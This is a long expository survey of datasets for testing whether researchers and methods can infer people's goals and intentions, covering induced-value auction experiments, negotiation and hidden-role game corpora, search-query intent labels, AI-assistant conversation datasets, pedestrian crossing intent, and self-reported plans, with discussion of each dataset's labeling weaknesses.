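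The table shows what three different selling prices would earn.

| Posted price | Ask $1.50 | Ask $2.00 | Ask $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 (keep) | $2.00 (keep) | $2.00 (keep) |
| $1.75 | $1.75 (sell) | $2.00 (keep) | $2.00 (keep) |
| $2.50 | $2.50 (sell) | $2.50 (sell) | $2.00 (keep) |
| $4.00 | $4.00 (sell) | $4.00 (sell) | $4.00 (sell) |

The student's price determines whether the card sells, but not how much the student receives for it. Asking less than $2 risks selling a $2 card for less than it is worth, as in the second row, and asking more risks turning down a price above $2, as in the third. Asking exactly $2 never earns less than any other choice, whatever the posted price, so a student's guesses about the posted price and attitude to risk shouldn't matter.

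On their first try, 204 of the 245 students (about 83%) missed $2 by more than five cents. With feedback and another attempt, 69% still missed. Their prices tended to be too high and depended on the upper limit, which should have made no difference.

Cason and Plott concluded that some students had mistaken the task for a first-price auction, in which the lowest offer wins and the seller receives the price they asked for. Under those rules it makes sense to ask for more than $2. If the posted price is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a limit H, a student who asks b expects to earn

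2 × b/H + b × (1 − b/H)

The first term covers the cases where the student keeps the card, and the second covers those where the student sells it. The sum is largest at b = (H + 2)/2, which is $3 when the limit is $4 and $5 when the limit is $8. The misunderstanding would explain why the prices were too high and why they rose with the limit.

If the card had been a coffee mug, an economist who saw owners asking $5 for a mug that other people would buy for $2 might have reported an *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more once you own it. If the asking prices had also changed with the limit, the economist might have added that people have no fixed value for the mug and construct one from the numbers they are shown. Both claims would attribute the prices to unusual preferences. With the $2 card, we can see that the students made a mistake, because the researchers had set the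 preference themselves.

The value implied by an asking price depends on which rules the student thinks apply. With a limit of $8, asking $5 for the card implies a value of $5 if the student understands the rules, but $2 if the student thinks the first-price rules apply.

### Were the students confused, careless or guessing?

Mistakes on this task cost students little. If every posted price up to the limit H is equally likely, asking b instead of $2 costs an average of (b − 2)²/2H. With a limit of $8, asking $3 costs about six cents and asking $5 costs about 56 cents. Six cents gives students little reason to think harder, so dominance may have been weak for those who were only slightly off.

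Guessing would also produce some of the pattern. A student who picked a number at random between zero and the limit would ask for $2 on average when the limit was $4 and $4 when it was $8, so the average would rise with the limit even if the student had no theory about the rules. Cason and Plott had some further evidence for their explanation, because some students' statements about what they should be paid fitted the first-price rules.

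Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, tested the explanation on 269 undergraduates in Athens. The card was worth €5 and posted prices ran up to €8. About half the students played by the original rules, under which the best price is €5, and the rest played by first-price rules, under which it is €6.50. Just before choosing, each student had to memorize either one letter or six. If people confuse the two games, memorizing six letters should make them do so more often.

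Drichoutis and Nayga found no evidence that students mistook the original task for a first-price auction. When students had to remember six letters, their prices were best explained as random choices, though those who did well on a reasoning test were largely unaffected. An earlier team had also reproduced the original errors, but the results of its further tests did not fit the first-price explanation either.

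In the Athens design, students could earn €8 for recalling the letters correctly, more than the €5 card was worth. The researchers set the recall payment higher so that students wouldn't ignore the letters, but this also gave students a good reason to put more effort into the letters and less into the card. The random choices may therefore partly reflect a sensible response to the payments rather than an inability to work out the answer.

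Value inference depends on which account is right. If people consistently apply the wrong rules, a method that accounts for this can work backward from the price to the value. But if they choose at random, no method can recover the value, because the price carries no information about it.

A more basic limitation of the $2 card data as a test is that every student had the same value, so a program that always outputs "$2" would get a perfect score without using any data on behavior. The data are good for checking a model of people's errors, but to test inference, a researcher would need to give students cards worth different amounts and hide those amounts from the method.

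### A gap that confusion did not explain

Economists at the University of Zurich replied to Cason and Plott with an experiment that tested whether confusion is necessary for an apparent endowment effect. They analyzed data from 139 students (69 buyers and 70 sellers). The students first traded a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs. They went down a list of 21 prices, from 0 to 20 francs, and said at each one whether they would trade, instead of naming a price themselves. The screen showed what each choice would earn, and the students had to enter the payoff from each choice correctly before moving on.

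About 70% made the best choice on this version. The list moved in steps of one franc, so the researchers couldn't detect small errors. That doesn't explain the improvement, because only about 23% of the students in Cason and Plott's data chose correctly even if we allow a 50-cent error. The list and the displayed payoffs probably made the rules easier to understand.

The students then went through the same procedure for a box of chocolates. Buyers were willing to pay 4.78 francs on average, and sellers wanted 8.62. The researchers then looked only at the 81 students who had made the best choice for the card and entered every payoff correctly on the first attempt in both tasks. In this group, buyers were willing to pay 4.63 francs on average, and sellers wanted 7.64. The gap shrank from 3.84 francs to 3.01 but was still large.

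Both sides can therefore be right, because confusion can produce data that look like an endowment effect, and the same pattern can also appear without confusion. The Zurich researchers didn't claim to know what causes the remaining gap.

The researchers also had no ground truth for the chocolates, because they had not induced a value for them. They assigned whole sessions at random to buying or selling, so it is unlikely that the sellers liked chocolate far more than the buyers did. A method that infers a value of about 4.60 francs from the buyers and 7.60 from the sellers may be accurate for both groups, because what the chocolates are worth to a person may depend on whether that person is buying or selling.

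Even so, the design is useful for building datasets. Researchers can use a task with a known value to identify people who understand the rules, then have the same people do the task with something they care about, such as chocolates. The first task checks the method, but researchers still don't know the true value each person places on the chocolates.

### Games with private goals

Laboratory card sales are short, and the participants don't talk. Public game datasets contain conversation and longer records of behavior, but the reward is often less closely tied to the goal.

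Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook released Deal or No Deal in 2017. It contains about 5,800 negotiations in which pairs of online workers typed messages to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each worker saw private point values, chosen so that the whole set was worth ten points to each of them. If they couldn't agree, both scored zero.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing three books, two hats and a ball. Ana gets one point for each book, three for each hat and one for the ball. Ben gets two points for each book, one for each hat and two for the ball. They earn the most points in total if Ana takes the hats and Ben takes everything else, which gives her six points and him eight. But Ana may open by insisting on the ball so that she can later appear to concede it in exchange for the hats. A method that treats her demands as her preferences will wrongly infer that she values the ball highly.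 Her point values are known, so this is a good test of whether a method can distinguish bargaining tactics from preferences.

The payments were less well designed for this purpose. Workers earned 15 cents per conversation, plus five cents for a top score, so turning a five-point deal into a seven-point one usually earned them nothing more. The point values are better thought of as assigned goals with a small bonus than as induced values in Smith's sense.

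CaSiNo, which Kushal Chawla and colleagues released in 2021, has 1,030 conversations between pairs of people playing campers who divide packages of food, water and firewood. The researchers gave each person a random order of priority, with items worth five, four or three points, and points counted toward a bonus. They also asked participants to think of personal reasons for needing each item, such as needing water for a long hike. Participants had to find reasons that fitted the priorities they were given, so a method that infers a love of hiking from such a conversation could be right or wrong, and the dataset provides no way to check.

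Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so alliances and betrayals decide who wins. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published about 17,000 messages from 12 games. Players marked each message as truthful or deceptive as they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. If a player promises support and attacks a turn later, the moves look the same whether the promise was a lie or the player changed their mind, but the label made at the time of sending distinguishes the two.

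The marks record what the sender meant by each message, but not the plan that a lie served. Only about 5% of messages are lies, so a program that labels every message truthful would be about 95% accurate without catching a single lie. This makes plain accuracy a poor score here.

In hidden-role games, a card secretly puts each player on a team, and players try to work out who is on the other side. Werewolf Among Us, a dataset by Bolin Lai and colleagues, has transcripts and video of 199 such games. The card assigns the goal, but in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, the game in much of the dataset, other players can swap the cards without the owner knowing, so someone may spend the whole discussion helping a team they no longer belong to. We should score methods that infer goals against the role the player believes they have, because the final card decides who wins but may have had no influence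 on what the player said.

Cooperative play removes the incentive to hide a goal. In Overcooked-AI, which Micah Carroll and colleagues released in 2019, two players share a kitchen and score points together for each soup they cook and deliver. The public recordings include about 15 games between human pairs on each of five kitchen layouts. The overall goal is the same in every recording, so the recordings can't be used to test whether a method can tell overall goals apart. The smaller goals, such as fetching an onion or leaving the pot to a partner, vary, but the players chose them and the recordings don't label them.

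| Data | Size | What the researcher knows | Source of the goal | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Plott | 245 students | Value of the card | Paid for | Online supplement to the article |
| Deal or No Deal | About 5,800 conversations | Each person's value for each item | Assigned, with a small bonus for a top score | GitHub |
| CaSiNo | 1,030 conversations | Each person's order of priority | Assigned, with a bonus for points | GitHub |
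| Diplomacy messages | About 17,000 messages from 12 games | Whether the sender meant to deceive | The game sets the aim of winning; players choose when to lie | ConvoKit, a collection of conversation data from Cornell |
| Werewolf Among Us | 199 games | Each player's role | Assigned by card | Hugging Face |
| Overcooked-AI | About 15 games on each of five layouts | The shared score | Assigned | GitHub |

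### Recovering social motives from payoff choices

In all these games, payment sets the players' goals. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) instead studied motives that people bring with them, such as generosity and envy. They used the binary dictator game, in which one person chooses between two ways of allocating points to themselves and someone else. The other person can't respond, so the chooser has no reason to bargain or fear revenge.

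In one experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. The researchers had programmed every character with a fixed motive, using the formula

U = (weight on self × own gain) + (weight on other × other's gain)

The weights were 1 and 1 for the utilitarian character, 1 and 0 for the selfish one, and 1 and −1 for the competitive one, which wanted the other player to lose. A fourth character, with weights of −1 and 0, tried to reduce its own points.

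A single choice often revealed little. When an option gave the chooser four extra points and the other player two, the utilitarian, selfish and competitive characters all took it. An option that took two points from the chooser and gave the other player four was more informative, because of these three, only the utilitarian character chose it.

Stanley and colleagues modeled an observer who starts with a spread of beliefs about the two weights and updates them by Bayes' rule after each choice. They scored the model by negative log-likelihood, which adds up −ln(p) over all predictions, where p is the probability the model gave the student's actual answer. A prediction adds about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%, so lower scores are better. The model scored 5,811, compared with 10,684 for the same model without learning and 13,272 for random answering. They also tried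 more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into a few fixed types, and the best of these scored about 8,500.

These scores measure how well the model predicted *the students' guesses* about the characters, not whether it identified the characters' motives. One alternative model started with the correct list of the four character types and how common each was, which the students didn't have. It predicted their guesses worse than random answering would, with a score of 17,381.

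Stanley and colleagues directly tested whether motives can be recovered by running simulations that paired 63 simulated observers with 15 simulated choosers. After 24 rounds, the correlation between the chooser's programmed generosity and the observer's estimate was 0.886, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Erratic choosers' motives were harder to estimate, with a correlation of roughly 0.80 to 0.84 over the last three rounds. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favorable because the simulated choosers made errors exactly as the model assumed. The students in Cason and Plott's experiment show that people may err quite differently.

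In the other experiment, 73 students played each other. Every payoff was a random number from one to five, which gives 625 possible games. The researchers compared 526 formulas for how people weigh their own points, other people's points and the gap between them. The best formula, which had seven adjustable quantities, suggested that most people care about a stranger's points but give their own about nine times as much weight.

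Nobody had independent knowledge of these students' motives, so the nine-to-one ratio can't be checked. The researchers showed that when simulated players followed the winning formula, their procedure picked it out of the 526 once there were more than 76 games per player. But that check works only if the true formula is among the 526. The students received course credit for taking part. If their points had no effect on what they took home, they lost nothing by giving some away, and the ratio may not hold for money.

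### Players who explore or show off

A score is also a poor label when a player deliberately lowers it, which sometimes is still consistent with wanting a high score. In a ten-round cooking game, for example, a familiar dish might earn three points per round. A new dish has a 30% chance of being worth six points and is otherwise worth one. Its value stays the same throughout the game, so a player who finds that it earns six can keep making it. Trying the new dish earns only 2.5 points on average, so a method that looks at one round at a time will classify this choice as a mistake or as evidence that the player doesn't care about points.

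Over the whole game, the player does better by trying the new dish once and then cooking whichever dish earns more. This gives 2.5 points in the first round and an average of 3.9 in each of the other nine, for a total of 37.6, compared with 30 for always cooking the familiar dish. The label "wants a high score" is right, but the method fails because it assumes the player already knows what every dish is worth.

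Showing off gives a player another goal besides the one the game rewards. A player may throw plates across the kitchen to amuse a partner, or tell a riskier lie than necessary in a hidden-role game to entertain viewers. Many of the Werewolf Among Us games come from YouTube, where the players knew they had an audience. If a method correctly infers that such a player wanted to entertain people, scoring it against the game's label will count the answer as wrong. Smith allowed for people enjoying the game itself. Enjoyment that rises with profit doesn't make the label less accurate, because it pushes people in the same direction as the money, but enjoyment that comes from losing points in a showy way does.

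Researchers could separate these cases by changing the game:

- **The number of rounds left.** In the last round, trying the new dish costs half a point on average and teaches the player nothing they can use. Someone exploring for the sake of the score should stop, but someone who is simply curious may carry on.
- **The pay per point.** If a point is worth $1 instead of ten cents, a stunt that loses two points costs $2 instead of 20 cents, so people should do fewer stunts. Exploration in the ten-round game still pays, and someone who cares only about average earnings should explore just as much.
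- **The audience.** Hiding the play from partners and viewers removes most of the reason to show off. It shouldn't change what a player does to learn the game.

None of the game datasets in the table varied the pay per point, so with those data we can only guess which explanation fits a wasteful move. Asking players to write down their plans, as one educational game does, would help explain individual moves. Varying the pay also works for players who don't want to admit that they were showing off.

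## Search sessions and the gap between searchers' and observers' labels

People who use a search engine usually bring their own goals, so researchers can't take the label from an instruction or a payment schedule. They have to ask the searcher or guess from the record of the search. Web search researchers have done both for the same queries, so we can compare the guesses with the searchers' answers.

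### What a search log records

A session log lists what a person typed, which results appeared, which ones the person opened, and when. Carterette, Kanoulas and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2014 Session Track*, print a typical record. Shortened, it looks like this:

| Seconds from start | Action |
|---|---|
| 8 | Types "quit smoking" |
| 13 to 21 | Views the third result |
| 27 to 55 | Views the first result |
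| 55 to 61 | Views the sixth result |
| 61 to 69 | Views the fifth result |
| 78 | Types "quit smoking cold turkey" |

The researchers had told this searcher that a friend wanted to quit smoking, and had asked for information on several methods. Most observers would guess that the searcher smokes and wants to stop, and the log fits both explanations equally well. The times help a little, since 28 seconds on one page and six on another suggest the first was more useful, but they don't show who the information was for.

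The instructions also contained the words "cold turkey", so the searcher may have copied them into the second query. People pursuing their own goals have no instructions to copy from. Assigned goals may therefore be easier to infer from queries than real ones.

### Three reasons to type the same words

Much of the research on search intent uses three categories from Andrei Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002). In a *navigational* query, the person wants to reach a particular website. In an *informational* query, they want to read about something, and in a *transactional* query, they want to do something online, such as shop or download a file. Someone who types the name of a kettle shop could have any of these intents. They may want to visit its home page, find out whether it is reliable, or order a kettle.

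Broder warned that inferring intent from a query is "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". He estimated how common each category was using a survey and a log from AltaVista, an early search engine. In the survey, 24.5% of 3,190 respondents said they wanted a specific site. Broder also read 400 queries from the log and classified 20% as searches for a specific site.

These totals are fairly close, but that doesn't show that the individual guesses were right, because the survey and the log covered different searches and different people. Only about 10% of those who saw the survey answered it, and fewer than 1% of their queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log.

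### Eleven academics and their own queries

To find out whether outsiders can label a query correctly, researchers need the searcher's own label for it. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne et al., 2012) describes how such labels were collected. Colleagues of the researchers installed a browser plugin that kept a list of their Google searches on their own computers. From time to time, they labeled queries from the previous 48 hours and sent them in, leaving out any they preferred to keep private. Eleven academics labeled 605 queries.

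*Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) compared the searchers' own labels with outsiders' labels. Four of the researchers filled in the same form for the searchers' queries, and at least two of them labeled each query. The form covered seven dimensions, including the topic, Broder's categories, and whether the person wanted text, a picture, a video or a map.

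The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a searcher and an assessor label the same 100 queries, and each calls 90 informational and 10 navigational. They agree on 82 informational queries and two navigational ones, or 84% of the total. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

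| What the form asked about | Assessors with each other (reliability) | Assessors with searchers (validity) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Broder's category | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Text, picture, video or map | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Need for a trustworthy source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Link to a particular time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Link to a particular place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| One specific fact or general information | 0.26 | 0.05 |

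On Broder's categories, the assessors matched the searchers only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.09. An assessor could still have agreed with the searchers on most queries, as in the example, because the searchers marked 546 of the 605 queries as informational. The kappa is also imprecise because there were only 70 navigational and 30 transactional labels. But the assessors agreed with each other at 0.29 on the same queries, so the small number of these labels doesn't easily explain why they agreed less with the searchers.

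The result for time shows more clearly that assessors can agree with each other and still disagree with the searchers. The assessors reached a kappa of 0.48 with each other, which Verberne and colleagues count as moderate agreement (0.4 or more), but only 0.14 with the searchers. Berkovitch and colleagues found the same pattern in phone recordings, where observers agreed more with each other than with the assigned goal.

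This may happen because queries often leave out what the searcher wants. Of the 90 queries that searchers linked strongly to a particular time, only two contained a word about time. None of the 33 queries from people who wanted pictures contained the word "image" or "picture", and one was just "photosynthesis". Two assessors who see that query will probably both wrongly assume that the person wanted to read about photosynthesis.

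Disagreement between assessors is more informative than agreement. If only one label can be right and two assessors choose different ones, at least one of them is wrong, so low agreement is a good reason to reject a set of labels.

In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) point out that hiring more assessors to label whether web pages are useful to a searcher doesn't help if the assessors share a misunderstanding. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, they collected careful feedback from a small number of real searchers, then chose the language model and instructions whose labels matched it best. Those labels agreed with the searchers better than the labels from any group of human labelers they studied. The same approach could work for intent, with a small set of searchers' own labels used to check a much larger set of attributed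 ones.

Verberne and colleagues had a small and unusual sample. The participants were scientists and PhD students, and they marked 250 of their queries as about computers. They labeled 55 queries each on average, with a standard deviation of 73, so a few people must have supplied a large share of the data. The assessors were colleagues of the searchers and had designed the form, which should have made their task easier than a stranger's. On the other hand, only about 12% of these queries were navigational, half the share in Broder's survey. Outsiders might do better at labeling ordinary searches if more of those searches name a well-known site.

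The searchers' labels may also contain errors. Searchers rated how important it was that the result be trustworthy on a four-point scale, and different people may use the same scale differently, so an assessor who understood the query perfectly could still choose a different number.

### When searchers' own answers look wrong

Verberne and colleagues recommend using searchers' own labels as test data where possible. In *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) had already asked a larger and more ordinary group of searchers for such labels, and many of the answers were hard to believe.

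The study started with 49,919 queries from the German web portal T-Online. Two online workers labeled each query using Broder's categories, plus "commercial" and "local", and could give it more than one label. The workers often disagreed. At least one of them labeled 39% of the queries transactional, but both did so for only 11%.

The researchers then invited people who had just typed one of these queries to answer a short questionnaire, and 549 did. Only 35% of them said they wanted a specific site they already knew, although both workers had labeled 68% of the same queries navigational. The searcher's labels matched the workers' exactly for only 11% of the queries, but this is a strict measure because a query could have several labels. Agreement on single categories ranged from 45% for navigational to 85% for local.

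The workers guessed badly if the searchers' answers are right, but many of those answers look unreliable. Some searchers typed an address such as "Facebook.com" but didn't say they wanted a particular site. Others, asked to describe the perfect result for their search, described what they wanted from searches in general. The researchers' plausibility checks flagged about 76% of the answers. Even without the check on descriptions of the perfect result, only 260 of the 549 answers passed.

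Among these 260 answers, the two groups' results were much closer, with searchers labeling 56% navigational and workers 63%. However, the checks had removed answers partly because they conflicted with what an outsider would expect. For example, the researchers counted an answer as implausible if someone searched for eBay and didn't report a commercial interest, though that person may have wanted news about the company. Removing such answers raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are correct.

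The questionnaire was probably part of the problem. One answer that counted as transactional was that the person wanted a website where they could begin or continue their search, which could describe almost anyone using a search engine. This may help explain why 78% of the searchers were classed as transactional. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that people may not have read the instructions, may have found the questions confusing, or may not have known exactly what they were looking for. They think people are unlikely to have forgotten, because the invitation appeared right after the search.

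Asking searchers to label their own queries therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. A person can know why they typed "Facebook.com" without knowing which of a researcher's categories it belongs in. The academics in the Verberne study had agreed in advance to label their searches and had practiced on three queries, whereas the T-Online users had clicked on a link in the middle of a search. The two groups differed in so many ways that we can't tell how much the preparation helped.

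Lewandowski and colleagues recommend expert labelers with clear instructions. Experts would apply the categories more consistently, but they still couldn't tell whether the person who typed "photosynthesis" wanted a picture. It would make more sense for searchers to describe their purpose in their own words and for trained labelers to sort the descriptions into categories. Broder did something similar with a sample of 200 survey responses and estimated that 36% of the queries were transactional. The survey's fixed answers, which covered only shopping and downloads, had given a minimum of about 24%.

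### Search and conversation data that researchers can get

Companies seldom publish search logs, partly because of the outcry after AOL released its users' searches in 2006. Most available search sessions with known goals come from studies that assigned participants a task.

The quit-smoking session belongs to a collection from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search engine evaluations organized by NIST, the US standards institute. The collection has 1,564 sessions from 2011 to 2014, according to *Evaluating Retrieval over Sessions* by Carterette, Clough and colleagues. University of Sheffield staff and students produced most of the early sessions, and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers produced the 1,257 from 2014. NIST's *TREC 2014 Session Track* page has the 2014 sessions, the task descriptions and a file that links the sessions to the tasks. The web pages people searched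 are in a separate collection, ClueWeb12.

Some of the TREC tasks are useful for testing inference because they share a subject but have different goals, so a method that only recognizes the subject can't distinguish them. In one task about depression, the searcher has to find out the symptoms and treatments. In another, the searcher wants to know whether an unhappy friend is depressed and how to help. The 2014 data also have about 21 sessions per task, so a method can be tested on different people with the same goal.

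As with other assigned searches, the participants may not have cared about the answer. The researchers asked the 2014 workers to search for at least three minutes, and the median session lasted about 2.8 minutes. Many workers may have stopped because they had nearly reached the required time rather than because they had found what they needed.

*An Intent Taxonomy of Legal Case Retrieval* (2023) applies the same approach to legal search. Its 36 participants completed tasks designed for different search intents, and the researchers recorded their clicks, mouse movements and reasons for clicking. The researchers left out searches made out of personal interest because they couldn't simulate these realistically in a laboratory.

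In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) asked people to submit real conversations with AI assistants and say what they had wanted, either by choosing from six categories or by writing their own answer. The resulting dataset, User Reported Scenarios, has 1,846 cases from 712 people in 23 countries.

Users labeled a request to explain photosynthesis as if to a nine-year-old "seek creativity" and a question about how long vegan croissants keep "ask for advice". Many outsiders would call both factual questions. The users may have had purposes that their wording doesn't show, such as preparing a lesson, or they may have understood the categories differently from the researchers. A few sentences from each user about their purpose would help distinguish these explanations.

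The dataset has other limits as a test of inference. Participants chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers extracted the initial question from each one, so the dataset offers little data for methods that need to follow a goal through a long exchange. Nobody submitted a valid new category. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their six categories cover most uses, but participants may also have found it easier to choose from a list than to write an answer.

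| Data | Size | Source of the intent label | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Session Track, 2011–2014 | 1,564 sessions | Assigned | Public; 2014 files on NIST's website |
| Legal case searches | 108 sessions with 843 queries | Assigned | Researchers promised release after publication |
| Verberne and colleagues' queries | 605 queries | Stated by searchers and attributed by assessors | Researchers announced plans for release |
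| User Reported Scenarios | 1,846 cases | Stated, mostly as a choice from six categories | GitHub; public for research with users' consent |

Newer conversation collections are much larger, but their size doesn't make up for the lack of users' own labels. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories that 2,626 people in the US agreed to share for payment. The researchers split more than 1.1 million prompts into about 395,000 conversations at changes of topic. The histories contain prompts, answers and timestamps, but no separate statement of what each person wanted. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) draws on 102,740 ChatGPT conversations that users made public through the share button. These users didn't know that researchers would study them, which makes their behavior more natural, but nobody asked them about their goals.

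When such collections have intent labels, the labels usually come from observers. For *ShareChat* (2025), a language model reads each conversation and lists the user's intentions. *WildSEEK* (2026) lets human annotators read what came before a prompt but not what the user wrote afterward. This prevents them from inferring the intent from later behavior, but they still don't have the user's own statement of it.

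*Asking Grok* (2026) studies why people on social media call on the AI assistant Grok, for example to verify a claim or to make a joke. A language model assigned the labels, and two research assistants labeled a sample of 500 exchanges for comparison. The research assistants agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.673, far higher than the assessors in the Verberne study reached on Broder's categories. But agreement between outsiders doesn't show that their labels match the users' intentions. Someone who asks Grok whether a politician's claim is true may want to know, or may want to embarrass the politician's supporters.

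Two studies collected labels from the users themselves. In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024), a model guessed the category of each participant's prompt, and the participant accepted the guess or chose another category. This takes little effort, but people may accept a guess that is only roughly right, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) combines users' self-reports with labels from outside annotators and a model for conversations about tasks such as choosing a gift or planning a trip. Researchers could use this design to repeat the Verberne comparison for AI assistants, although the participants in this study worked on assigned tasks.

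### Does this pedestrian want to cross?

Developers of self-driving cars want to know whether someone at the curb intends to cross. For *PIE* (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) recorded more than six hours of video from a car in Toronto and selected 1,842 pedestrians. Over 700 people watched short clips and answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Each clip received five answers from people in a laboratory and ten from online workers, and the average became the label.

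Learning the pedestrians' true intentions would have required interviewing them on the street, which the researchers considered infeasible. They validated the labels by measuring agreement among the viewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online.

These figures describe the reliability of the average answer, which is higher than that of a single viewer because individual errors partly cancel out. If one viewer's reliability is r, the average of k viewers has a reliability of

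kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Working backward from 0.93 with ten viewers gives about 0.57 for a single online worker, and the same calculation gives about 0.87 for a single person in the laboratory. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between viewers. If everyone thinks a person waiting for a bus is waiting to cross, the average will be wrong too, and the viewers did find pedestrians near bus stops confusing.

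The pedestrians' later behavior provides a partial check on the viewers' judgments. The viewers had judged that 512 of the 514 people who crossed in front of the car wanted to cross. Rasouli and colleagues found this reassuring, but the viewers thought that about 77% of all the pedestrians wanted to cross, and someone who answered "yes" for every clip would have been right about all 514.

The harder cases are the 898 people, almost half the dataset, who the viewers thought wanted to cross but who didn't cross in front of the car. The video doesn't show whether they were waiting for the car to pass, changed their minds, or never wanted to cross.

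In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) describe the PIE labels as probabilistic estimates rather than ground truth. They chose not to use the intent labels in JAAD, an older dataset, because its annotators had automatically marked all bystanders as not intending to cross. When they tested four models on PIE with three possible answers (wants to cross, doesn't want to, or unsure), accuracy ranged from 70% to 76%. Always answering "wants to cross" would have scored about 75%.

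PIE is suitable for testing whether a model's judgments of pedestrians' intentions match people's, which may be what a cautious self-driving car needs. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page offers the videos and labels under the MIT License, which allows free reuse. To measure how often viewers judge intentions correctly, researchers would need pedestrians with known goals. They could randomly tell volunteers at a street corner either to cross or to wait for a friend, film them, and show the clips to viewers.

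Other datasets record observers' judgments in more detail. In *PSI* (2021), which covers more than 300 pedestrians, annotators marked when they believed a person's intention had changed, and they often chose different moments. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) adds more than 5,600 reasons to the PIE labels, such as that two people were just talking at the roadside. These are observers' explanations, not the pedestrians' own. Five people rated how correct the reasons were, but the videos were their only evidence too.

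## Recordings in which people state their own intent

PIE's researchers couldn't stop pedestrians to ask what they wanted. When researchers can question the people they record, the timing affects how useful the answers are. People who state a goal before acting can't adjust it to fit the outcome, but they may abandon it minutes later. People asked during a task still remember why they clicked, but the question interrupts them. Asking afterward can't disturb the behavior, but by then people know the outcome and may adjust their answers to fit it.

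### Before acting: plans built inside a game

Crystal Island is a game that teaches microbiology to middle-school students. The player investigates an outbreak at a research station by talking to characters, reading books and posters, and testing objects in a virtual laboratory. *Robust Player Plan Recognition in Digital Games with Multi-Task Multi-Label Learning* (Goslen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with a planning tool. Players drag in a block for one of 20 goals, such as "Explore Island", and fill it with blocks for the steps they mean to take, chosen from a list of 55. A finished plan records an intention as well as a goal, because it includes how the player expects to reach the goal.

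The researchers collected data from 144 eighth-graders, who played for an average of 95 minutes during remote science classes. The game prompted them to make plans, and they could also open the tool whenever they liked.

The game logs each student's play as one long list of events, so the researchers had to decide which events belonged to which plan. They split the log at every use of the tool and assumed that whatever a student did next served the plan as it then stood. Suppose a student plans to learn about the outbreak, reads a poster, talks to a character, and then reopens the tool to plan some laboratory tests. The reading and talking are labeled "learn about outbreak", and what the student does next is labeled with the new plan. This produced 385 stretches of play, ranging from 1 to 454 events.

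The method works only if students keep their plans up to date, but Goslen and colleagues noticed that some left old plans in the tool and opened it less often as the game went on. If a student opens the tool once and then plays for an hour, a plan from the first few minutes becomes the label for the whole hour, and that label is wrong for much of it even though the plan was truthful when the student wrote it.

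The researchers removed some outdated labels by checking whether a student had carried out every step of a plan since last using the tool. If so, and the plan was still there, they dropped its goal from the labels for the next stretch. This removed 77 goals. They then trained a neural network to identify which of five broad kinds of goal each student had chosen, and its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.45. The score was calculated for each kind of goal and then averaged, so a rare kind counted as much as a common one.

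The gain is weak evidence that the cleaning helped. Most of it came from one kind of goal, "communicate findings", which accounts for only about 5% of the labels. Its score rose by 0.11, while the scores for the other four changed by between −0.02 and +0.05. The cleaning changed both the training and test labels, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. A fairer comparison would score both networks against the same cleaned labels.

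Cleaning also has a drawback, because the student's actions now help decide the label. A student who has taken every planned step may still want to explore the island, but the rule drops that goal anyway. The rule can't add a goal the student never chose, which limits the mislabeling. It also doesn't detect when a student gives up halfway through a plan, which Goslen and colleagues suggest as future work.

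Students could choose only from the blocks provided. All five kinds of goal concern solving the scientific mystery, so a student who mainly wanted to get the assignment over with had no block for that goal.

### While acting: reasons for single clicks

In *OPERA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked people for their reasons as they shopped. Participants installed a browser plugin and used Amazon as they normally would for four weeks. The dataset, OPeRA, has 692 sessions from 51 shoppers. It contains 28,904 actions, two thirds of them scrolls, and the page on screen at each action.

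After an action, the plugin had an 8% chance of opening a pop-up that asked for an explanation. Shoppers had to say, for example, why they had clicked "buy now" or what they were looking for when they scrolled. They gave 604 answers, about one for every 48 actions.

Random timing is a strength because shoppers couldn't choose which clicks they were asked about. But pop-ups on 8% of the 28,904 actions would come to about 2,300, nearly four times the number of answers. Some kinds of action may not have triggered the pop-up, and shoppers may have closed it without answering. If they skipped the questions they found hard, the dataset overrepresents clicks with an obvious reason.

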